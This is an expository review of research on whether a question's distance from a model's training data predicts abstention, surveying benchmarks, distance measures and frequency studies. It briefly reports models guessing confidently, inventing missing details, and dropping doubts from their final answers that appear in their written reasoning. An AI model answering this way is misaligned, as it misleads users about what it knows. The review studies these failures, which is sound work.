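# Does distance from training data predict when language models decline to answer?

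## What counts as declining to answer, and what might predict it?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training from a very large body of books, web pages and other writing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions, illustrates its grading with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is nearly right but not precise enough, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply in which the model is "not certain of the exact value" counts as no attempt.

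Declining in this way is called abstention, and one hypothesis is that models abstain when a question is far from the text in their training data. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It found that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted its abstentions much better than retrieval scores or sentence embeddings did, the two measures in the study closest to the idea of distance. Embeddings still improved the prediction modestly after the researchers accounted for confidence.

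### Abstention and its neighbours

Abstention here means declining to answer because of missing knowledge or uncertainty, either in words ("I don't know") or by choosing an "abstain" option where a test offers one. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer, and lists five forms: the model replies that it cannot assist, disputes the question, sets out several views without choosing, answers cautiously with a warning about risk, or declines for lack of knowledge or certainty. A theory about missing knowledge mainly concerns the last form.

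Their framework gives each question *x* and draft answer *y* three scores between 0 and 1. The score *a*(*x*) measures how far anyone could answer the question as posed, *c*(*x*, *y*) measures the model's confidence in its answer, and *h*(*x*, *y*) measures how well the question and answer fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. In between, the designer picks the rule, such as a weighted average or a threshold. The coke question has a definite answer and harms nobody, so the decision depends on *c*. Distance from training data fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because researchers usually compute it from the question alone, as they would *a*(*x*), but hope it can stand in for *c*(*x*, *y*), which also depends on the model and its draft answer.

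A safety refusal differs from abstention in that the model declines because answering could be harmful, and it may do so even when it could answer well. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found that the two behaviours are distinct inside models but not independent. When they altered a model's internal activity to suppress abstention, the model also answered more of the harmful requests it would otherwise have declined.

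Denying a question's premise is a separate case. If a model is asked why Napoleon sold Alaska and replies that he never owned it, the model has stated a fact, perhaps with great confidence. Benchmarks often define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes refusals on policy or safety grounds but counts a reply that points out a false premise as abstention.

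A wrong guess can look just like a correct answer. The reply "28.0" doesn't show whether the model had a garbled record of the figure or had no record and produced a plausible number. Some replies fall between guessing and abstaining, as when a model writes that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. Researchers often use a second language model to grade such cases, but these graders make mistakes. The one in *AbstentionBench* was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with a numbered option for abstaining, though that setting is less like ordinary use.

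### The hypothesis, step by step

A model's training distribution is the range of text in its training data, together with how often each kind of text occurs there. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish that text, so outside researchers need substitutes. One is the sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can use embeddings to calculate how close a question is to a reference collection. Another substitute is retrieval, in which researchers search an outside source such as Wikipedia for text relevant to the question and treat a good match as a sign that public writing covers the subject well. Researchers also count words, or use the number of people who view the Wikipedia page about the question's subject.

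The hypothesis is that a model has learned less about questions that lie far from its training text, and declines to answer them for that reason.

The first step in this reasoning can fail because the results of a Wikipedia search may not reflect what is in the training text. Wikipedia is only one of many sources, and a search can fail because the query is badly worded.

Distance may also be a poor measure of what a model knows. The coke question probably resembles a lot of writing about fuels and energy, so an embedding could place it close to training text even if the figure itself hardly ever appears. A question can also be far from the training text when the model can answer it, either because it is a bizarrely worded question about a famous fact or because it asks for a sum that nobody has written down but the model can work out.

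Even if distance from training data perfectly predicted what a model knows, the model might still fail to decline when it doesn't know the answer, and there is a lot of evidence that models do fail at this. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with questions on which a model should abstain. The questions fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, events have moved on since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the intent is unclear. An example of a missing detail is a question about how much Prednisone to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, that omits the dog's weight. For some of the mathematics and science questions, they took ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final sentence. They then measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have.

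Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set. Meta's Llama models scored about the same on average whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built on, and they often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning frequently contained doubts that were missing from their final answers.

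These results bear only indirectly on the coke question, because that question has an answer. *AbstentionBench* sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable, so a question counts as answerable even if the model being tested lacks the relevant fact. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also notes this limit. *PhantomBench* (2026) helps address it by testing models on invented concepts. Its results indicate that behaviour on these is a reliable proxy for behaviour on real but rare concepts.

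*AA-Omniscience* tests this more directly, since all its questions have answers and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, so abstaining lowers it. In the 2025 results, more accurate models were not always better at abstaining. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

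The best current models do far better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October revision without the questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Carbon also has the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so its low rate doesn't come just from declining everything. Some language models now abstain reliably on this kind of question, though others still guess.

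If distance affects abstention only through knowledge, and both relations are linear, then the correlation between distance and abstention is the correlation between distance and knowledge multiplied by the correlation between knowledge and abstention. If each of those is 0.5, the overall correlation is only 0.25.

### Other explanations

Even if models abstained more often on distant questions, distance might not be the reason. The main rival explanation is that a model abstains when its internal confidence falls below some level. While producing an answer, a model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the probability of the answer it chooses can serve as a measure of confidence. These probabilities are often too high or too low, so researchers use separate questions to rescale them until, say, answers at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The result is called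 calibrated confidence. Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, which gives verbal confidence.

Confidence and distance could both explain abstention, because distance might lower confidence. But if distance affected abstention only by lowering confidence, a distance score should not improve predictions of abstention once confidence is known. An improvement suggests that distance also affects abstention in some other way, though it could also mean that the researchers measured confidence imperfectly.

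A model may decline to answer because of surface cues, the visible features of a question such as its topic, its length or the type of answer it asks for. For example, it could learn in training that requests for exact dates tend to end in "I don't know", and decline them whether or not it has learned the date. Embeddings capture topic and question type, so if they predict when a model declines, that supports the surface-cue explanation at least as well as it supports distance.

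The prompt also affects how often models abstain, sometimes greatly. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues found the same sensitivity by accident. They told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With wording that worked on GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the top threshold, even though the questions were no closer to or further from the training text.

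The remaining account is that declining is a habit set during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. The *AA-Omniscience* index adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half.

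Differences between models fit the habit account well. On the same 1,000 questions, the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed abstained between 27% and 82% of the time. The researchers excluded a Llama model because it abstained on only 4%. A distance score based on Wikipedia is the same for every model, so it cannot explain that spread. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues could see how training changed the habit because Tülu 3's developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Training on example replies and then on preferences between replies improved abstention in most of the six groups. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced it.

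### Four claims to keep apart

People who say that distance "predicts when models don't know" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a signal | What researchers would have to show |
| --- | --- |
| It predicts accuracy | The model's answers are right more often at some values of the signal than at others |
| It predicts abstention | The model declines more often at some values than at others |
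| It causes abstention | Changing the signal, and nothing else, changes how often the model declines |
| It makes a good abstention trigger | A rule that declines past some threshold prevents enough wrong answers to justify the right ones it discards, and does so better than the alternatives |

A common measure for the two claims about prediction is AUROC. It is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen question the model declined as more likely to be declined than a randomly chosen question it answered. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers can also calculate AUROC for wrong answers against right ones, and the two scores can differ widely for the same signal. For example, a model that never abstains has no abstentions to predict, but the popularity of the names in its questions might still predict which of its answers are wrong. The gap is smaller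 for verbal confidence. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, it was worse than calibrated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped to predict abstention in all four models.

A high AUROC is not enough to establish causation. If someone deleted a Wikipedia article, the retrieval score for questions on that subject would drop, but a model that answers from memory would behave as before. The score itself therefore cannot be the cause. At most, it reflects a cause, such as how much the training text contained about the subject, and testing that would require changing the training text or the model's internal state.

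Whether a trigger is useful depends on how much right and wrong answers matter in a particular use. Suppose a rule makes a system decline 30 questions out of 100, of which it would have got 20 wrong and 10 right. If a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining scores zero, the rule raises the total score by 10 points. If a right answer adds three points instead, the same rule lowers the score by 10, although its AUROC is unchanged.

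## How can a question's distance from training data be measured?

A researcher measuring how far a question lies from a model's training text would ideally have that text, but usually doesn't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

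Some researchers study models whose developers publish the training text, such as the OLMo family, so they can measure distance directly. Others measure distance from a substitute, such as an open collection of web text.

Some evidence supports using one web collection in place of another. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five open collections. Ranking the questions by these counts gave much the same order in each collection, with Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings on a scale from -1 to 1, between 0.87 and 0.97. An open collection is therefore probably a decent guide to what a closed one contains about trivia, though it is a worse guide to text that a company licensed or generated for itself.

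### Cosine similarity to training documents

With a collection in hand, a researcher can run the question and every document through the same embedding program and calculate how closely their embeddings line up. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

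Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses invented embeddings with three numbers each. Suppose the question about the heating value of coal coke has the embedding (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The three documents below also have length 3, so the fraction's denominator is always 9.

| Invented document | Invented embedding | *a* · *b* | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
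| Guide to industrial fuels | (2, 1, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 |
| History of steelmaking | (2, 2, -1) | 2 + 4 - 2 = 4 | 0.44 |
| Review of a poetry book | (2, -2, 1) | 2 - 4 + 2 = 0 | 0 |

The maximum similarity is 0.89 and the mean is 0.44. If the collection also held a million poetry reviews, the maximum would stay the same but the mean would fall almost to zero, so researchers usually average over only the nearest documents. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, calculated the maximum and the mean over the 1,000 nearest documents. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) calculates a distance in a similar way, subtracting each cosine similarity from 1 and averaging the results over the 100 nearest items, though its reference set contains training questions, not pretraining text.

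Searching a whole collection is slow. Yauney and colleagues used two collections, C4 and the Pile. C4 has about 365 million documents, and searching the Pile took 90 seconds per question on a distributed server. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take 25 hours.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses less computation by comparing each prompt with a random sample of 10,000 training documents instead of the full collection. The nearest document in a small sample is usually farther away than the nearest one in the full collection, so the raw scores need a baseline. For this, the study embedded 2,000 sentences from other training documents. With one of its embedding models, specific prompts were closer to the training text than generic prompts were, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 in cosine similarity on average. Small differences in cosine similarity can be real, but a single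 score, such as 0.6, means little by itself.

A more serious problem is that the nearest document may not be the relevant one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of OLMo 3's training text for semantic duplicates of test problems, which pose the same problem in different words. The closest match was a duplicate 90% of the time for a set of basic programming tasks, but only 28% of the time for competition problems from the site CodeForces, even though 77.5% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches. In many cases, then, the document with the highest similarity score only resembled the problem.

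### Counting word sequences

One can also measure distance without embeddings by counting how many times the question's n-grams occur in the training text. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits text.

A corpus of a trillion tokens contains far too many different n-grams to tabulate in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead indexes the text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. In the paper's toy example, the string "aabaca", reading from each of the six letters to the end gives, in alphabetical order, "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The entries that begin with "a" are all next to each other, so a program only has to find the first and last of them to know that "a" occurs four times. Phrases can be counted the same way, and on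 a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used a suffix array to search the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the RedPajama models. Their simplest score for a question *z* is the average count

*S*(*z*) = (1 / |*G*(*z*)|) Σ Count(*g*)

where *G*(*z*) is the set of n-grams in the question and the sum runs over each n-gram *g* in that set. Their example is a question about which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, published on "Feb 21, 1848". They list five of its three-token sequences. "21, 1848" occurs 4,649 times in total. "Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into "Man", "if" and "esto", occurs 1,616,091 times. The average over the five is about 344,000, and "Manifesto" alone supplies 94% of it. One common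 sequence can therefore hide the rarity of everything else in a question.

Their second score is less sensitive to this because it uses ratios and logarithms. For each n-gram it takes

log[(Count(all *n* tokens) + *ε*) / (Count(first *n* - 1 tokens) + *ε*)]

and averages the results. The tiny constant *ε* (10⁻⁸) keeps the formula defined when a count is zero. The ratio is the share of cases in which the last token follows the tokens before it. That makes it a measure of how predictable the wording is, which isn't the same as how much the corpus contains on the subject. The fragments of a very rare surname may nearly always follow one another, and would then score well.

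### Counting people, places and things

Exact word matching also misses text that refers to something by another name. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that a document may call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". "Buffalo" can also mean the city or the animal. Adding aliases to the search made the results less accurate. As the researchers retrieved more passages per entity, the share that concerned the entity fell to 84% for a search on the exact main name, and to 27% for a search that included aliases and ignored capital letters. The share stayed above 97% for their own method, which labels each mention in the corpus with the entity it refers to.

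Kandpal and colleagues used such labels to count the documents that might state a particular fact. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. This is probably the best counting measure for studying what a model could have learned. But it requires the correct answer, so a system can't use it to decide whether to answer.

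### Entity popularity

Popularity can be measured without the training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) defines it as the monthly Wikipedia page views of the question's subject, which is Dante in the Dante question. One reason to use page views is that they are free to look up, whereas labelling the entities in billions of tokens takes a great deal of computing. The other is that OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so mentions of the subject in it could not be counted.

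Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether page views track how often a name occurs in training text. They counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text, and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type from a random sample. The average Spearman correlation between mentions and page views was 0.76 overall, but 0.10 among the rare entities alone and 0.41 among the common ones.

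The selection explains part of this pattern. When a sample contains only very famous and very obscure subjects, a measure can get a high correlation just by separating the two groups, and there is less variation to detect within each group. Even so, a correlation of 0.10 is very low, and obscure subjects are where it matters most that a model declines when it should.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their frequency in the Pile. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports only 0.35 between page views and the frequency of names in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Some researchers replace page views with the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata, a public database of facts. That looks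 like a poor substitute, because its correlation with frequency in Dolma, an open training corpus, is 0.26 in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025).

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests page views by comparing them with the average log-probability that each model assigns to the tokens of an entity's name. The correlation averaged 0.70 over 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This suggests that page views reflect how often entities appear in training data, though a name made up of ordinary words may get a high probability even if the entity is obscure.

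### Perplexity

The probabilities a model gives to a text can also serve as a measure of distance, with no corpus at all. The model reads the question and assigns each token *x*ₜ a probability given the tokens before it. For *m* scored tokens,

perplexity = exp[-(1/*m*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)]

Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity indicates that the text is typical of what the model learned. Unlike page views, perplexity differs from model to model, as a measure of distance from a particular model's training data should.

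Perplexity depends on a question's wording as much as its subject. A misspelt question about Paris may have a higher perplexity than a fluent one about a town that doesn't exist.

A model's perplexity on a question could measure the question's distance from training data, but its perplexity on its own answer measures its confidence. A study that used answer perplexity as a distance score would therefore be testing the rival explanation, that confidence predicts when models decline to answer.

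Answer perplexity is a bad guide to distance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Its summaries had lower perplexity for the unfamiliar publishers than for the BBC. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 for detecting unfamiliar articles, which is worse than chance.

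### Distance inside the model

Ren and colleagues proposed to use the model's own embeddings instead. As a network processes a text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states in the last layer of the part of the network that reads the input, which gave one embedding *z* per text. They then fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of the training examples. It has a centre *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The out-of-distribution score of a new text is its Mahalanobis distance from that centre:

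MD(*z*) = (*z* - *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* - *μ*)

Many papers use the square root of this score, which gives the same ranking. The term *Σ*⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary less. Suppose the training examples have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances 4 and 1, and their centre is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their scores are 4/4 = 1 and 4/1 = 4, respectively.

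A text can get a high score just by being odd in ways unrelated to the training domain. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a second Gaussian to general web text from C4 and subtracting the text's distance to it. A negative result means the text is closer to the training examples than to general web text. With the correction, the AUROC for telling CNN and *Daily Mail* articles apart from BBC ones rose from 0.65 to 0.83. Dialogues and forum posts were easy to detect with or without it.

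These scores compare an input with real training data, but only with a narrow set, either BBC articles or a collection of translated sentences. A general-purpose assistant is trained on the web, so its training examples and the background would largely be the same. The method also requires access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o.

### What Kumaran and colleagues measured

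GPT-4o was the main subject of the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, and they used two measures that need neither its training text nor its hidden states. The first is the RAG score, named after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of giving a model retrieved text to read before it answers. They calculated it as follows:

1. Search Wikipedia for the question and take the top five results.
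2. Collect the first 500 characters of summary text from up to three articles that the program can open.
3. Convert the question and each extract into embeddings of 384 numbers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public embedding model.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the question and each extract, and keep the highest.

Retrieval failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers gave these a score of 0. Over all 1,000 questions, the mean score was 0.280 and the standard deviation was 0.247.

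If 320 scores are exactly 0, those figures imply that the other 680 averaged about 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Roughly 60% of the variance in the RAG score would then come from whether the search returned anything, and 40% from how well the text matched. But a search can fail even when Wikipedia covers the subject. The lowest score was -0.165, so at least one question with a retrieved article scored below every question without one.

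Retrieval may find text on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the opening of an article about the award could match it closely without naming the winner.

The researchers also measured how hard each question was for GPT-4o by running the model 20 times per question, with the answer options in different orders, and taking the share of runs in which it was right. The RAG score's correlation with this share was 0.034, so it accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in difficulty. Given how they built the RAG score, it is probably a poor measure of the amount of public writing on a subject. The alternative is that this amount has almost no bearing on whether GPT-4o gets these questions right. Difficulty in a multiple-choice test also depends on how tempting the wrong options are, which would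 weaken the correlation further.

Their second measure uses only the questions' embeddings. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the 1,000 embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 10 components, which account for 23% of the variance. Each question is then described by 10 numbers that roughly reflect its topic and wording. To give an invented example, one component might run from sport to chemistry. The strongest correlation between any component and difficulty was 0.17, and the strongest between any component and the RAG score was 0.20.

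The RAG score compares a question with short extracts from Wikipedia, and the components compare it only with the other 999 questions, so neither measure compares it with any model's training data. A component isn't a distance, since neither end of it is "far" from anything. If these measures fail to predict abstention, that is evidence against the idea that public coverage or topic drives it, but only weak evidence about whether distance from GPT-4o's training data does.

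### Do the measures agree?

If all these methods measured the same underlying distance, they should rank questions or tasks in a similar order. Yauney and colleagues tested this on a varied set of fewer than 20 tasks called BIG-bench Lite, comparing each task with C4 and with the Pile. Besides maximum cosine similarity and perplexity, they used two measures that compare whole datasets. One is the KL-divergence between word distributions,

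KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) log[*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)]

which is zero when every word or word pair *w* is equally frequent in both datasets and grows as the frequencies diverge. The other, MAUVE, compares the spread of two sets of embeddings, and a higher score means that they are more alike.

These different kinds of measure were not significantly correlated, and some of the estimated correlations had the wrong sign. On C4, the correlation between MAUVE and maximum cosine similarity was -0.48, so tasks that looked closer to the training text on one measure tended to look farther away on the other.

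With so few tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But two good measures of the same thing should correlate much more strongly than that, as the maximum and mean versions of cosine similarity did, at 0.95.

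## Do models know more about questions close to their training data?

Models do know more about questions close to their training data if "close" means that the training text often contains the fact being asked about. Similarity in topic or wording alone has a much weaker link to correct answers, and in several experiments that link disappears.

### Documents that contain the fact

The best evidence comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its correct answer. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models whose training text is public. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest version of BLOOM, an open model, correctly answered 25% of questions when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The same pattern appeared in a second family of models and on Natural Questions,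 a set of real Google queries.

Questions about rare facts are hard for a model that has to answer from memory, but they aren't hard in themselves. Human annotators, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text, did best on the questions with the fewest documents. When the researchers gave the models a paragraph containing the answer, the models also did better on rare facts.

To test causation, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts. They then deleted every document that mentioned a sampled question's subject and answer together, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, the two models differed little because both did badly.

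The deleted documents made up about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, so the size of this general decline is unclear. But a slight decline probably can't explain such a large drop, and the experiment is still strong evidence that covering a fact more often in the training data makes a model more likely to know it.

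The number of documents that mention the subject also predicted accuracy overall, as did the number that mention the answer. But neither count correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A subject's fame therefore seems to help because text about famous subjects tends to contain more facts about them.

### Famous subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested whether models answer more accurately about popular subjects, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views and using a new set of 14,000 questions called PopQA. Across ten models, the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to about 0.4, in the strongest version of GPT-3. Larger models did better than smaller ones mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions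 about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%.

How much accuracy rose with popularity depended on the type of question. It rose clearly when the question asked who directed a film, but when the question asked which country something was in, accuracy was high regardless of popularity. The models were probably guessing from the name, for example that a village with a Polish name is in Poland. So a correct answer doesn't always mean that a model has learned the fact.

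Later work suggests that popularity predicts accuracy largely because facts about popular entities appear more often in training data. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and compared several predictors of their accuracy on PopQA. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views for either one. It was also the best predictor for other developers' models, which had trained on a wider range of text.

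Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model knows, however. During training, the largest of these models learned 8% of the facts in the rarest group and forgot 5.2% of those in the most frequent group. It also did better on common facts when the text named both the subject and the answer, instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president".

The name used in the question also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question about the same person under different names. The open model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test on PopQA, 23.7% of such pairs got inconsistent answers. Sometimes the less official name worked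 better. The model got José García Castro's sport wrong, but got it right when the question called him Pepillo II.

These errors show that a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it. Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each person or thing, and each name for it, occurred in the training text of ten open models. Both counts predicted accuracy, but when the researchers controlled for one, the other's correlation with accuracy was weak (0.06 to 0.15 for the person or thing, and 0.04 to 0.10 for the name).

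The effect of popularity also varies between recent models, according to *Beyond Questions* (2026), which compared GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on subjects of high, medium and low popularity. Llama 4 Scout's precision, the share of its output that was correct, stayed between 51% and 54% in all three groups. This is weak evidence against a general effect of popularity, because the study measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, which is a poor guide to how often the subject's name occurs in training text.

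### Similar topics and wording

The studies above count people, places and things. Yauney and colleagues asked more broadly whether a model does better on text that resembles anything in its training data.

In one experiment, Pythia-6.9B was more accurate on text closer to its training data, which is mostly English. The model had to decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Researchers translated the posts from English into several other languages. The model did best on the English posts, and its accuracy fell gradually as the researchers translated a larger share of each post. They found a similar decline on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

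The task was the same in every language, so differences between tasks can't explain this result. But the gap between English and other languages is very large, and the similarity measure was too coarse to rank the other languages against each other. The result therefore shows little about two English questions that differ slightly in distance from the training text.

The researchers then compared the tasks in BIG-bench Lite. If similarity helps, performance should correlate positively with similarity scores and negatively with divergence and perplexity, which are higher for less familiar text. The table gives the correlations for prompts without worked examples.

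| Measure | Expected sign | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence in word pairs | - | -0.06 | -0.10 | -0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | -0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Maximum cosine similarity | + | 0.08 | -0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean cosine similarity | + | 0.07 | -0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the input | - | 0.09 | -0.13 | -0.16 |

None of these correlations is significant after correction for the number of tests. The most interesting is the -0.67 for Flan-T5, the best-performing of the three models, which had a p-value of 0.005 against a corrected threshold of 0.0017. All five of Flan-T5's correlations also have the expected sign, so similarity of wording may matter for that model. The results for cosine similarity, the measure closest to the one in the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, give much less reason to expect an effect.

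Comparing whole tasks mixes similarity with difficulty, so the researchers also compared examples within each task. The examples that Pythia got right were not significantly closer to their nearest training document than the ones it got wrong. They repeated the test with a T5 model that had extra training on a set of language tasks. Its accuracy was unrelated to how similar an example was to either the original training text or the extra training examples.

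A variation on the forum task shows how this can happen. The researchers asked the model to judge whether a post appeared before or after noon. The posts were about as similar to the training text as in the original task, but accuracy fell to chance because the posts gave the model no way to tell the time.

The paper states that it does not disprove the idea that similarity helps. None of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters, and if a model does badly on every task, its scores can't show what makes some tasks easier. All the tasks may also have been so close to the training text that the remaining differences didn't matter. Many BIG-bench Lite tasks test reasoning more than memory, so the results apply only loosely to factual questions.

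Zhang and colleagues used their n-gram counts for the RedPajama models to test whether wording predicts correct answers to factual questions. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of questions without supporting text, the counts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage that contains the answer, they found no relation between the counts and correctness. The average log-probability of the model's answer, a measure of confidence, did better than the counts on all three datasets.

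They also trained classifiers to recognise wrong answers, first from confidence alone and then from confidence plus frequency features. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Test and classifier | Confidence alone | With raw counts | With n-gram scores |
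| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, shallow decision tree | 77.3 ± 2.6 | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 77.2 ± 2.5 |
| CoQA, shallow decision tree | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |
| NQ-Open, shallow decision tree | 58.8 ± 7.6 | 72.7 ± 5.7 | 55.2 ± 14.1 |
| NQ-Open, neural network | 54.6 ± 11.1 | 58.8 ± 10.2 | 58.2 ± 13.6 |

The 14-point gain on NQ-Open is probably overstated. The gain is under 9 points over a single confidence cut-off, which scored 64.2 ± 12.6 on the same test. A spread this wide suggests that the test set was small.

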